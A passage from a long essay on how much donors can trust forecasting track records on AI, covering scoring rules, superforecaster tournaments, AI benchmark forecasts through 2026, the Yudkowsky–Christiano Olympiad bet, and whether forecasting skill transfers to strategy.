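The Brier score barely separates the forecasters even after a catastrophe. Its penalty for a single forecast can't exceed 1, and the forecaster who said 2 percent gets 0.96 that year. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets an infinite penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. Someone who said 0.1 percent gets a penalty of 6.9 in the year of the catastrophe, compared with 3.9 for someone who said 2 percent.

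Changing the score doesn't help during the quiet years, because the 0 percent forecaster leads on both scores. The donor can still avoid overreacting to that lead. Thirty quiet years are certain if there is no risk and have a 55 percent chance if the risk is 2 percent a year. A donor who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the 0 percent forecaster a 65 percent chance of being right and the other a 35 percent chance.

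AI strategists often disagree about low-probability risks, and forecasting tournaments provide little evidence about who judges them well. AI Impacts reports that IARPA's tournament organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent. Someone could be excellent at telling 30 percent from 50 percent but unable to tell 0.1 percent from 2 percent.

### Which questions count

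Forecasters can improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Suppose an underconfident forecaster answers only questions where the true chance of the event is 95 percent, and always says 85 percent. Their expected Brier score is about 0.06, where lower is better. Another forecaster answers only questions where the true chance is 60 percent, and correctly says 60 percent, for an expected score of 0.24. The second forecaster is perfectly calibrated but scores about four times worse because their questions are harder to predict.

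Mellers and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing each person's score with other people's scores on the same question. This corrects for difficulty, but not for people choosing questions they know more about than others do. The tournament encouraged that choice by giving anyone who skipped a question the average score of the others in their group. A funder may have to make decisions about a technology or a country that its staff know little about. A contest that required everyone to answer the same questions would be closer to the funder's situation.

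A long record can also contain much less information than it seems to. Gardner and Tetlock note that almost no one foresaw the uprisings of 2011 in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya, Yemen, Bahrain and Syria. A forecaster who had expected calm in all six countries would have made six errors, but a single mistake about how unrest spreads could have caused them all. Similarly, someone who expects rapid AI progress might do well on 40 questions about benchmarks because of that one belief. If the average correlation between the results is 0.2, the 40 questions are equivalent to between four and five independent ones, by the formula used earlier for related grants.

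### One winner among many

The more people who enter a contest, the better the luckiest of them will do. If 25,000 people guessed at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about 24 of them would get all ten right. With 100 questions, the luckiest would probably get about 70 right, and anyone who saw only that record would think it very unlikely to be chance. Gardner and Tetlock make the same point about commentators, who make so many predictions that a few are sure to be right.

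Testing the winners again on new questions exposes this kind of luck. If the 24 people with perfect scores guessed on ten more questions, the chance that any of them would get all ten right again would be only about 2 percent. The Good Judgment Project ran such a test every year and found people who stayed accurate, which is the best evidence that a long record in a large tournament reflects skill.

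Few people who advise on AI strategy have faced a test like that. If a donor has heard of someone only because a bold prediction came true, the donor should exclude that prediction and score the person's other forecasts.

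## Whether forecasting records hold up on questions about AI

Superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions that would be answered within about a year. A donor who trusts someone's forecasts about AI partly because of such a record is relying on the second step of the argument, that the skill carries over to AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, published a direct test of this step.

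### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject-matter experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both groups had underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students:

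| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes happened. If they were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance of this would be about 1 in 32,000. With the experts' probabilities, it would be about 1 in 500. A single surprise of this size would prove little, since events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

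The outcomes were not independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. If any world with an Olympiad gold would also have had the three high benchmark scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold alone, which is 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The right figures lie between these and the ones that assume independence. The superforecasters' probabilities look too low even on the most generous assumption, while the experts could more easily have been unlucky.

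Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The experts lost their advantage partly on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Some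 of their lead on AI may therefore come from general optimism about technology rather than knowledge of AI.

In earlier contests, by contrast, professional forecasters did better than AI experts. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional forecasters to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They underestimated progress, and did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI experts underestimated progress even more. So it is uncertain whether superforecasters are worse than experts at forecasting AI, but both groups made large errors despite their credentials.

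### Expecting slow change

Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

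The institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who habitually expect slow change, as Sempere warned against, do well on such questions. They can have an excellent overall record and still make very poor forecasts about AI.

Suppose a contest has 34 questions about slow-moving subjects, each with a 5 percent chance of a large change, and four questions about AI, each with a 70 percent chance. One forecaster always puts the chance of a large change at 5 percent, and another always puts it at 20 percent. Their expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

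| Forecaster | Slow questions | AI questions | All 38 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 5% | 0.048 | 0.633 | 0.109 |
| Always says 20% | 0.070 | 0.460 | 0.111 |

The first forecaster has a slightly better overall score but a much worse score on AI. A donor who wants advice about AI and looks only at the overall scores in the last column would choose the wrong person, though neither is good at forecasting AI.

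Nobody has shown that this habit caused the superforecasters' errors, and they may instead have known too little about AI. One critic of the tournament wrote that most participants, including the experts, knew little about AI and in 2022 considered its recent progress mostly hype. Studying AI should reduce that ignorance, but the habit might persist because forecasters are still rewarded for it on other questions.

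There is also very little data. If the results on the four AI questions had an average correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent questions, by the formula used earlier for grants. A donor can conclude that forecasters with good general records still missed one large surprise about AI, but can't estimate how often this would happen.

Forecasters have also overestimated change in some parts of AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of research papers and some economic measures. Moving every AI forecast toward faster change would have made the overestimates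 worse.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament also asked people how likely humanity was to suffer various catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate forecasters did not agree on these risks, so they had no shared view that donors might have had reason to adopt. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

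This result can't show who is right about the risks, because nobody knows yet what will happen by 2100. Forecasters could turn out to be right or wrong about extinction whatever their short-run record. The result also doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless on long-run questions in general.

But it does limit how useful these particular forecasters' records are. If accurate and inaccurate short-run forecasters have a similar mix of views about extinction, the two groups' extinction forecasts will be about equally accurate on average, whatever happens. A donor choosing between a pessimist and an optimist from the tournament would therefore get little help from their scores on the 38 questions.

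A weak relationship could still exist. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually fail to reach statistical significance. Scores based on 38 questions, some closely related, also measure skill imperfectly, which makes any correlation look smaller than it is. The participants were unusually good forecasters, so the tournament could not compare the risk estimates of good forecasters with those of bad ones.

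Another measure from the same tournament did favor the side with lower estimates of risk. The organizers asked participants to predict what other superforecasters and experts would say, hoping that doing this well would require understanding other people's views. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the fifth of participants who did this best with the fifth who did it worst. Among superforecasters, the best group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent and the worst at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 percent and 32 percent.

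The paper suggests that the people who gave low estimates may have understood their opponents' arguments best. A less flattering explanation is that their own views were typical. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with typical views will predict other people's answers well without understanding their arguments, while someone with unusual views will do badly even if those views are correct. The measure compares forecasts with opinions and not with events, so it can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

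The next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold distinctive views about long-run risk. It has also looked for near-term questions that would divide worried people from skeptics more sharply.

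### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people with a very different outlook to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI analyzed the answers of 421 respondents, most of whom AI Digest had recruited through X and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

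| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
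| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench. Part of the Cybench error came from the survey. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that AI Digest told respondents the best score was 35 percent, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent.

They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. Even these enthusiasts expected only about half the revenue that companies reached. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that explains only some of the gap. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion. Tripling would have given $19.2 billion. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological,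 radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that benchmarks were easier to forecast because forecasters had better data about past scores. If so, forecasting the effects of AI well will require better measurements of those effects as well as more skill.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The 2022 tournament had the same pattern, and Epoch AI's explanation is partly that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, differ largely over how closely benchmark progress tracks progress toward general intelligence, so scoring their benchmark forecasts would not settle the disagreement.

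Some people with good reputations did well in the survey. Peter Wildeford, who regularly does well in forecasting contests, came 14th, in the top 4 percent. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third. These results are consistent with forecasting skill carrying over to AI, but both people follow AI closely, so the results can't show how a skilled forecaster without that knowledge would do.

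After her earlier success, Cotra made new forecasts in January 2026, including one about the length of software tasks that AI models could complete with a 50% success rate. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that by early March this forecast already looked clearly too conservative. A good record on AI is more relevant than a record on elections, but a single good year may only show that the forecaster's assumptions suited that year.

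### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since collected a larger set of AI forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP surveys computer scientists, economists, other AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The aim, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is to find out what these groups believe about AI and why.

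Most of LEAP's questions have no answers yet, but AI systems reached or approached several forecasts for the end of 2026 months early:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32%, from a panelist more optimistic than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14%, median expert | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
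| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion, superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Benjamin Todd, the panelist in the first row, writes about AI and checked his own and other people's forecasts. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while experts came closer but also underestimated it.

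The coding result in the second row is less certain than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the median expert had not expected a score of 33 percent until 2030. But a reader pointed out that the test contained only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. If each problem is an independent trial, a score of 33 percent has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent, so it is clearer that the median forecast was too low than how far off it was.

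Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 percent. LEAP's experts had given AI a 60 percent chance of solving such a problem by 2040. Their forecast is harder to fault because it doesn't show how likely they thought a solution was by 2026.

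Todd attributes the errors in his early forecasts to two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often guessed a figure halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. Second, he thought about benchmark scores on the wrong scale. In his view, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, so he should have expected low scores to climb quickly. The advice to extrapolate the trend is therefore incomplete, because a forecaster still has to choose which years to use and how to measure progress. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved.

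Superforecasters have revised their views too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expects.

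One would expect this readiness to update from the Good Judgment Project's results, since frequent updating was the habit most closely associated with accuracy there. A tournament forecaster who corrects a mistake in time can still finish with a good score, but a funder who chose grants in 2022 on the assumption that AI would progress slowly can't go back and choose differently.

Expecting little change was still right for some questions. Todd and most other forecasters said that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Some famous predictions also overestimated the pace of progress. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and judged that four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human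 by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-getting predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it is a reason not to defer to whoever expects the fastest progress.

LEAP also has trouble writing resolvable questions about the most important outcomes. In one question, it asked respondents to predict what share of panelists would eventually choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, then changed the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert thought 23 percent of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23 percent chance. A good score on this question would show that someone can predict experts' opinions.

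### Deferring to Yudkowsky

Most influential thinkers about AI have never entered a forecasting tournament, so debates about their records rely on old essays and public bets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about AI, believes that misaligned AI is almost certain to kill everyone. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that people should be wary of adopting this estimate because his record on technology is "at best fairly mixed". Its examples include his earlier predictions that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could develop AGI before 2010.

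Yudkowsky's defenders objected that Garfinkel had deliberately chosen failures, and a list of failures can't show how often someone is right. Yudkowsky had claimed successes too, such as recognizing the importance of AGI early and coming out of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson better than Hanson did, but these were as hard to score as the failures. Some critics had said that only a long series of scored forecasts counted as a track record, and one defender complained that the same people then welcomed Garfinkel's unscored examples. A fair observer would have to apply the same standard to both lists, and by the definition used in tournaments, Yudkowsky had no track record, good or bad.

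Another reply was that people should learn from Yudkowsky's ideas even if they reject his probabilities. If his probabilities were twice as high as they should be, he would score badly in a tournament, but a funder deciding which dangers to study might still learn more from him than from a well-calibrated person who never proposed a new idea. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky, but anyone who gives it concedes Garfinkel's main point about the probabilities. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped or more explicitly defended his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

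Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual change, had tried to get better evidence by offering to bet Yudkowsky about almost anything. Yudkowsky replied that their views might not differ much in the short run. In his account, life goes on much as usual until AI suddenly becomes catastrophic, so both men would extrapolate the same trends until then. If so, even hundreds of short-run questions could not show which of them was right about what eventually happens. Christiano answered that people who make no distinctive short-run predictions can't later claim that short-run events proved them right.

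### What one prediction is worth

The two men did find one question they disagreed on, which was whether AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano recorded their forecasts in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, and Christiano gave 8 percent, close to the domain experts' figure in that year's tournament. In July 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

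Yudkowsky had the better forecast, though he too thought the event unlikely. The strength of the evidence for his judgment depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 2 to 1. Someone who had considered both men equally trustworthy on such questions should now favor Yudkowsky by 67 percent to 33 percent. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and the same person should have favored him by only 52 percent to 48 percent.

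Christiano proposed in advance that a win should earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which would double the odds in his favor. He also thought it would be reasonable to update very little, since neither of them had considered the question carefully. He expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40 percent.

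The result also depended partly on the choice of problems. Google's and OpenAI's systems solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If another of the six had been very hard, the systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have had the better forecast even though AI was just as capable. The outcome favored Christiano on a related question. He had given a 4 percent chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and the 2025 systems did not solve that year's hardest problem.

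A confident failure can count for much more than a success like Yudkowsky's. Suppose one person gives an event a 99 percent chance and another gives it 50 percent. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 50 to 1 in favor of the second person. The first person would need between five and six independent wins at 2 to 1 to cancel that. Yudkowsky's early predictions might deserve a penalty this large if he had stated them with such confidence, but nobody can calculate it without recorded probabilities. The predictions are also decades old, and his judgment may have improved since.

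Longer lists of predictions have a different weakness, which is that the ones most important to strategy may be too early to grade. A two-year scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays predicting very fast AI progress, judged that AI had met his expectations on benchmarks but that revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. The scorecard used figures from the spring of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue reached that total in the summer. It could not yet grade his forecasts of a US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence in the 2030s. A funder who agreed with those three forecasts would spend money very differently from one who didn't, whatever either thought about the benchmarks.

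## Whether good forecasters are good strategists

Someone could predict AI progress accurately and still give bad advice about how to respond to it. The third step in the argument for trusting forecasting records, that judging strategies depends mainly on forecasting skill, rules this out. Nobody has tested this step directly, because a test would require many strategy judgments with known right answers. Indirect evidence suggests that forecasting skill helps with some parts of judging strategies, but that a forecasting record doesn't test other parts.

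### The tasks in a strategy judgment

Suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay for a campaign for a new law. The law would require companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. An adviser to the funder has at least six tasks:

| Task | Example | Feedback | Does a forecasting record test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting capabilities | When will models have the abilities that the tests are meant to catch? | Benchmark results, often within months | Yes, if the questions were about AI |
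| Predicting reactions | Will legislators pass the law, and will companies obey it? | Some, after months or years | Partly |
| Estimating what the action changes | Would the law pass without the campaign? | Very little, because nobody sees the alternative | Hardly at all |
| Thinking of options | Could the funder do something better with the money? | Only if somebody else tries the missing option | No |
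| Noticing missing considerations | Could a weak law block a stronger one? | Occasional surprises and criticism | A little |
| Weighing outcomes | How much delay to useful products is the extra safety worth? | None | No |

Questions in forecasting tournaments have mostly been about politics, so a good record is relevant to predicting whether the law will pass. But tournament forecasters don't try to influence the events they predict, while the adviser has to predict how people will respond to what the funder does. For example, a well-funded campaign might lead AI companies to pay for a larger one against it. The adviser also has to guess how governments will treat AI systems that don't exist yet.

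A funder can sometimes measure the effect of funding a small project by selecting participants at random, but it can't do this with a national law. With a training course, for example, it could admit applicants by lottery and compare the careers of those admitted with the careers of those turned away.

Tournament organizers write the questions, so forecasters never have to think of options. Thinking of options can matter more than judging them accurately. Suppose a funder has four possible projects, worth 1, 2, 3 and 10 units of benefit. An adviser who values the first three perfectly but never thinks of the fourth will choose the one worth 3, while an adviser who thinks of all four and picks one at random will get 4 on average.

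Forecasters get some practice at noticing missing considerations, because they have to imagine different ways an event could come about. But the tournament organizers have already decided which event matters. A forecaster who gives a law a 70 percent chance of passing gets the same score even if they overlook that legislators might pass a weak version and then consider the problem solved.

Organizers could write questions closer to what strategists need to know, but these are harder to score. Paal, in *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, describes what Philip Tetlock calls a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Many of the most important decisions rest on abstract considerations that are very unlike the precise questions in tournaments. Paal concludes that tournaments have shown how to make forecasts more accurate, but not how relevant those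 methods are to decisions.

### Forecasting skill and general judgment

A forecasting record could still be evidence of skill at the untested tasks if they depend on the same general ability as forecasting. Forecasters disagree about how much of good judgment is forecasting. In *How can good generalist judgment be differentiated from skill at forecasting?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Linch (2020) asked readers for concrete differences between the two.

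One reader thought forecasting was perhaps 1 percent of good judgment and listed more than 30 other parts, such as setting an agenda, designing solutions and deciding how much effort a question deserves. Linch replied that many items on the list, including knowing whom to trust and when an analogy holds, were part of forecasting, so they disagreed partly about what "forecasting" means. Another reader cited the book *Prediction Machines*, which treats predicting and weighing trade-offs as separate parts of a decision.

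Linch's own answer divided good judgment into forming good enough models of the world and making good decisions with them. Forecasting is directly relevant only to the models. Even there, someone could have the world's best Brier score on useless questions. Linch added that in science and business, being right about something others have wrong is often more valuable than being right about everything they already have right. Tournaments that compare forecasters with one another reward this, but only on questions the organizers thought to ask.

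The best evidence for a general ability comes from laboratory tests. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, compared superforecasters with less accurate forecasters and with undergraduates who had never taken part in forecasting. The tests measured three qualities that don't depend on predicting events:

- **Consistency:** giving similar judgments about similar cases.
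- **Discrimination:** giving different judgments about different cases.
- **Coherence:** obeying the rules of logic and probability. For example, a coherent person can't think it more likely that a bill will pass and take effect by June than that it will pass at all.

The superforecasters matched or outperformed the other groups on all three. Mellers and colleagues concluded that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought.

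This is a reason to expect some link between forecasting and strategy, since a strategist who contradicts themselves will give bad advice. But a strategist could have all three qualities and still be wrong, for example by applying the same mistaken theory of how companies behave to every case without contradicting themselves.

### Research skill and strategic skill

A similar question is whether good AI safety researchers are good strategists. When Nanda gives talks about interpretability, audiences often ask big-picture questions, such as whether the research will really help with alignment. Nanda thinks they take the answers too seriously because they assume that a good researcher must be a good strategist.

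Nanda doubts that good researchers are necessarily good strategists, because feedback differs between research and strategy. Researchers who do well where they can quickly find out they are wrong may do much worse where they can't. The same reasoning applies to superforecasters, whose scores gave them regular feedback.

Some research is better evidence of strategic judgment than other research. Nanda describes many of his own projects as picking low-hanging fruit, which makes little use of the ability to think clearly about confusing problems. Groundbreaking work, such as Chris Olah's early studies of circuits inside neural networks, requires more of that ability, especially if a researcher does it more than once. But even this shows only that someone can reach an ambitious research goal, not that they can tell which goals will matter when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives.

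Deep technical knowledge is also less useful for strategy than outsiders might expect. A strategist needs either enough knowledge to notice when an idea is confused or experts to ask. Writing efficient code and knowing all the recent papers matter much less. Spending years among people who think about AI safety helps, but Nanda warns that people's opinions often reflect those of the people they talk to most.

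A reader who works in AI policy agreed that research doesn't automatically produce strategic skill, but argued that how much it helps depends on the kind of research. The reader thought that interpretability has such good feedback that it may make strategic thinking harder to learn. Fields with slower feedback, such as political science and the study of AI's effects on society, may teach it better.

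Political scientists may be better strategists because they study how governments and institutions behave. That knowledge helps them predict reactions, but not what AI models will be able to do. Slow feedback is unlikely to be the cause, since by Kahneman and Klein's conditions it should make any skill harder to learn. Another participant pointed out that poor feedback also makes it hard to know who is good. The belief that these fields produce better strategists therefore rests mostly on impressions.

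The policy reader suggested looking for political influence, such as a senior government job or a role in shaping export controls on AI chips, and argued that influencing policy requires strategic skill. Somebody objected that influence is a very different skill, since many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways. Someone who persuaded officials to adopt export controls has shown that they can predict and change what officials do, but people still disagree about whether the controls improve the outcome of AI development. Another reader noted that influential people also tend to have agendas, so outsiders can't always trust what they say.

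The policy reader also gave credit to people who had spotted a gap in AI governance or safety research years before it became important. The reader accepted that this looks like a special case of good forecasting, but pointed out that no Brier score would record it. Such people have shown that they can notice missing considerations, which tournaments barely test. But observers choose these examples after the fact, so they may forget the many gaps people pointed out that never mattered.

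When a reader asked how to evaluate strategic opinions, Nanda admitted to having no great answer. Competent people disagree so much that most of them can't be very right. Nanda had not found a much better sign of good judgment than a good record of non-trivial predictions. A coherent model of the world that seems to make correct predictions was another sign, but it was vaguer and gave more false positives. Nanda put particular weight on people whose views about interpretability Nanda had once found ridiculous and that later turned out to be right.

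Nanda's argument therefore supports treating forecasting records as weak evidence, in a field where the other evidence is also weak, rather than rejecting them. It may also be a mistake to look for one strategist to trust on everything. A participant in the same discussion thought technical alignment strategy, government strategy and AI welfare differ enough that an expert in one could be well behind the experts in another. If so, expertise in strategy is also fractionated.

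### How much an indirect sign is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly evidence weakens when it is indirect. The numbers are an illustration and not estimates. Suppose that people's forecasting records have a correlation of 0.7 with their true forecasting skill, that this skill has a correlation of 0.3 with their strategy judgment, and that records have no other link to strategy judgment. The correlation between records and strategy judgment is then the product of the two:

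0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21

If records follow a bell curve, the top 2 percent of people have records that average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. Their strategy judgment would then average 0.21 × 2.42, or about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between forecasting skill and strategy judgment were 0.6, the gain would be about 1.0. The table assumes that strategy judgment follows a bell curve too:

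| Correlation between forecasting skill and strategy judgment | Correlation between record and strategy judgment | Average gain from choosing the top 2% by record | Chance that a person chosen this way is an above-average strategist | Chance that the person is in the top 2% of strategists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.5 standard deviations | 70% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 1.0 standard deviation | 87% | 13% |

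Someone chosen at random would have a 50 percent chance of being above average and a 2 percent chance of being in the top 2 percent. A good forecasting record raises these chances in both rows, but most of the best forecasters are not among the best strategists.

Few funders have enough applicants to include many people in the top 2 percent. The best forecasting record among ten applicants would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Hiring the applicant with that record would improve strategy judgment by about 0.3 standard deviations with the lower correlation and 0.65 with the higher one.

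Tournament data somewhat support the figure of 0.7. If two records each correlate with skill at 0.7 and nothing else connects them, they correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. This is within the range of 0.37 to 0.65 that researchers have reported for the correlation between people's results in successive years.

Nobody knows whether the correlation between forecasting skill and strategic skill is 0.3, 0.6 or something else. To measure it, researchers would have to score many people's strategy judgments and compare the scores with the same people's forecasting records. They have no scores for strategy judgments, for the same reasons that strategists get little good feedback. Asking experts to rate strategists wouldn't solve the problem, because the experts might give higher ratings to people they knew to be good forecasters, which would create the correlation the researchers were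 trying to measure.

The assumption that there is no other link could also be wrong. If diligence improves both a person's record and their strategic thinking, 0.21 is too low. It is too high if the people with the best records spend several hours a day following the news and have little time left to think about AI.

### Scoring "what if" judgments

Researchers have scored one of the untested tasks, estimating what an action changes, by using simulated worlds that they can rerun. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind the earlier forecasting tournament, funded this work because intelligence agencies draw lessons from their failures. An agency might conclude, for example, that its analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there was little evidence that such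 lessons were usually right.

Foreign policy has the same problem. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) interviewed 15 experts, sorted American views of China into four schools of thought, and estimated how each school's forecasts would change if the past had been different. Members of the school most worried about China saw a 39 percent chance that it would lash out militarily within ten years, and would have seen a 32 percent chance if Taiwan had spent more on preparing its defense. None of the changes to the past in the study made a likely event unlikely.

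Scoblic and colleagues suggested that many famous turning points may have mattered less than experts think. But the figures are the researchers' own estimates of what experts believe. They can be used to find conflicts between a school's beliefs about the past and its forecasts, but not to determine what would have happened to China and Taiwan.

In a simulation, researchers can find out what would have happened under different conditions. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round of the FOCUS program, which used Civilization V, a computer game about building empires, among other simulations. The computer played a complete game against itself, and forecasters received a long report on it. In one game, the Inca became by far the most powerful empire. The forecasters then had to say what would have happened if the river around the Inca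 capital had dried up at the start. The researchers reran the game many times with that change and compared the results with the forecasts.

Four teams competed:

| Team | Members | Accuracy compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Raytheon BBN | Members of the public, screened with intelligence and personality tests | 0.37 standard deviations better |
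| Charles River Analytics | Not described | About the same |
| Control group | Students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University | (Baseline) |

Thirty superforecasters answered 100 questions over a year. They won three of the five rounds of Civilization V and every round of the other simulations. In one of these, a pandemic called PurplePox, forecasters received data from a single county and had to predict how the disease would have spread across a whole island if schools had closed early. Epidemiologists advising the superforecasters made their own predictions, which Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, called "way off."

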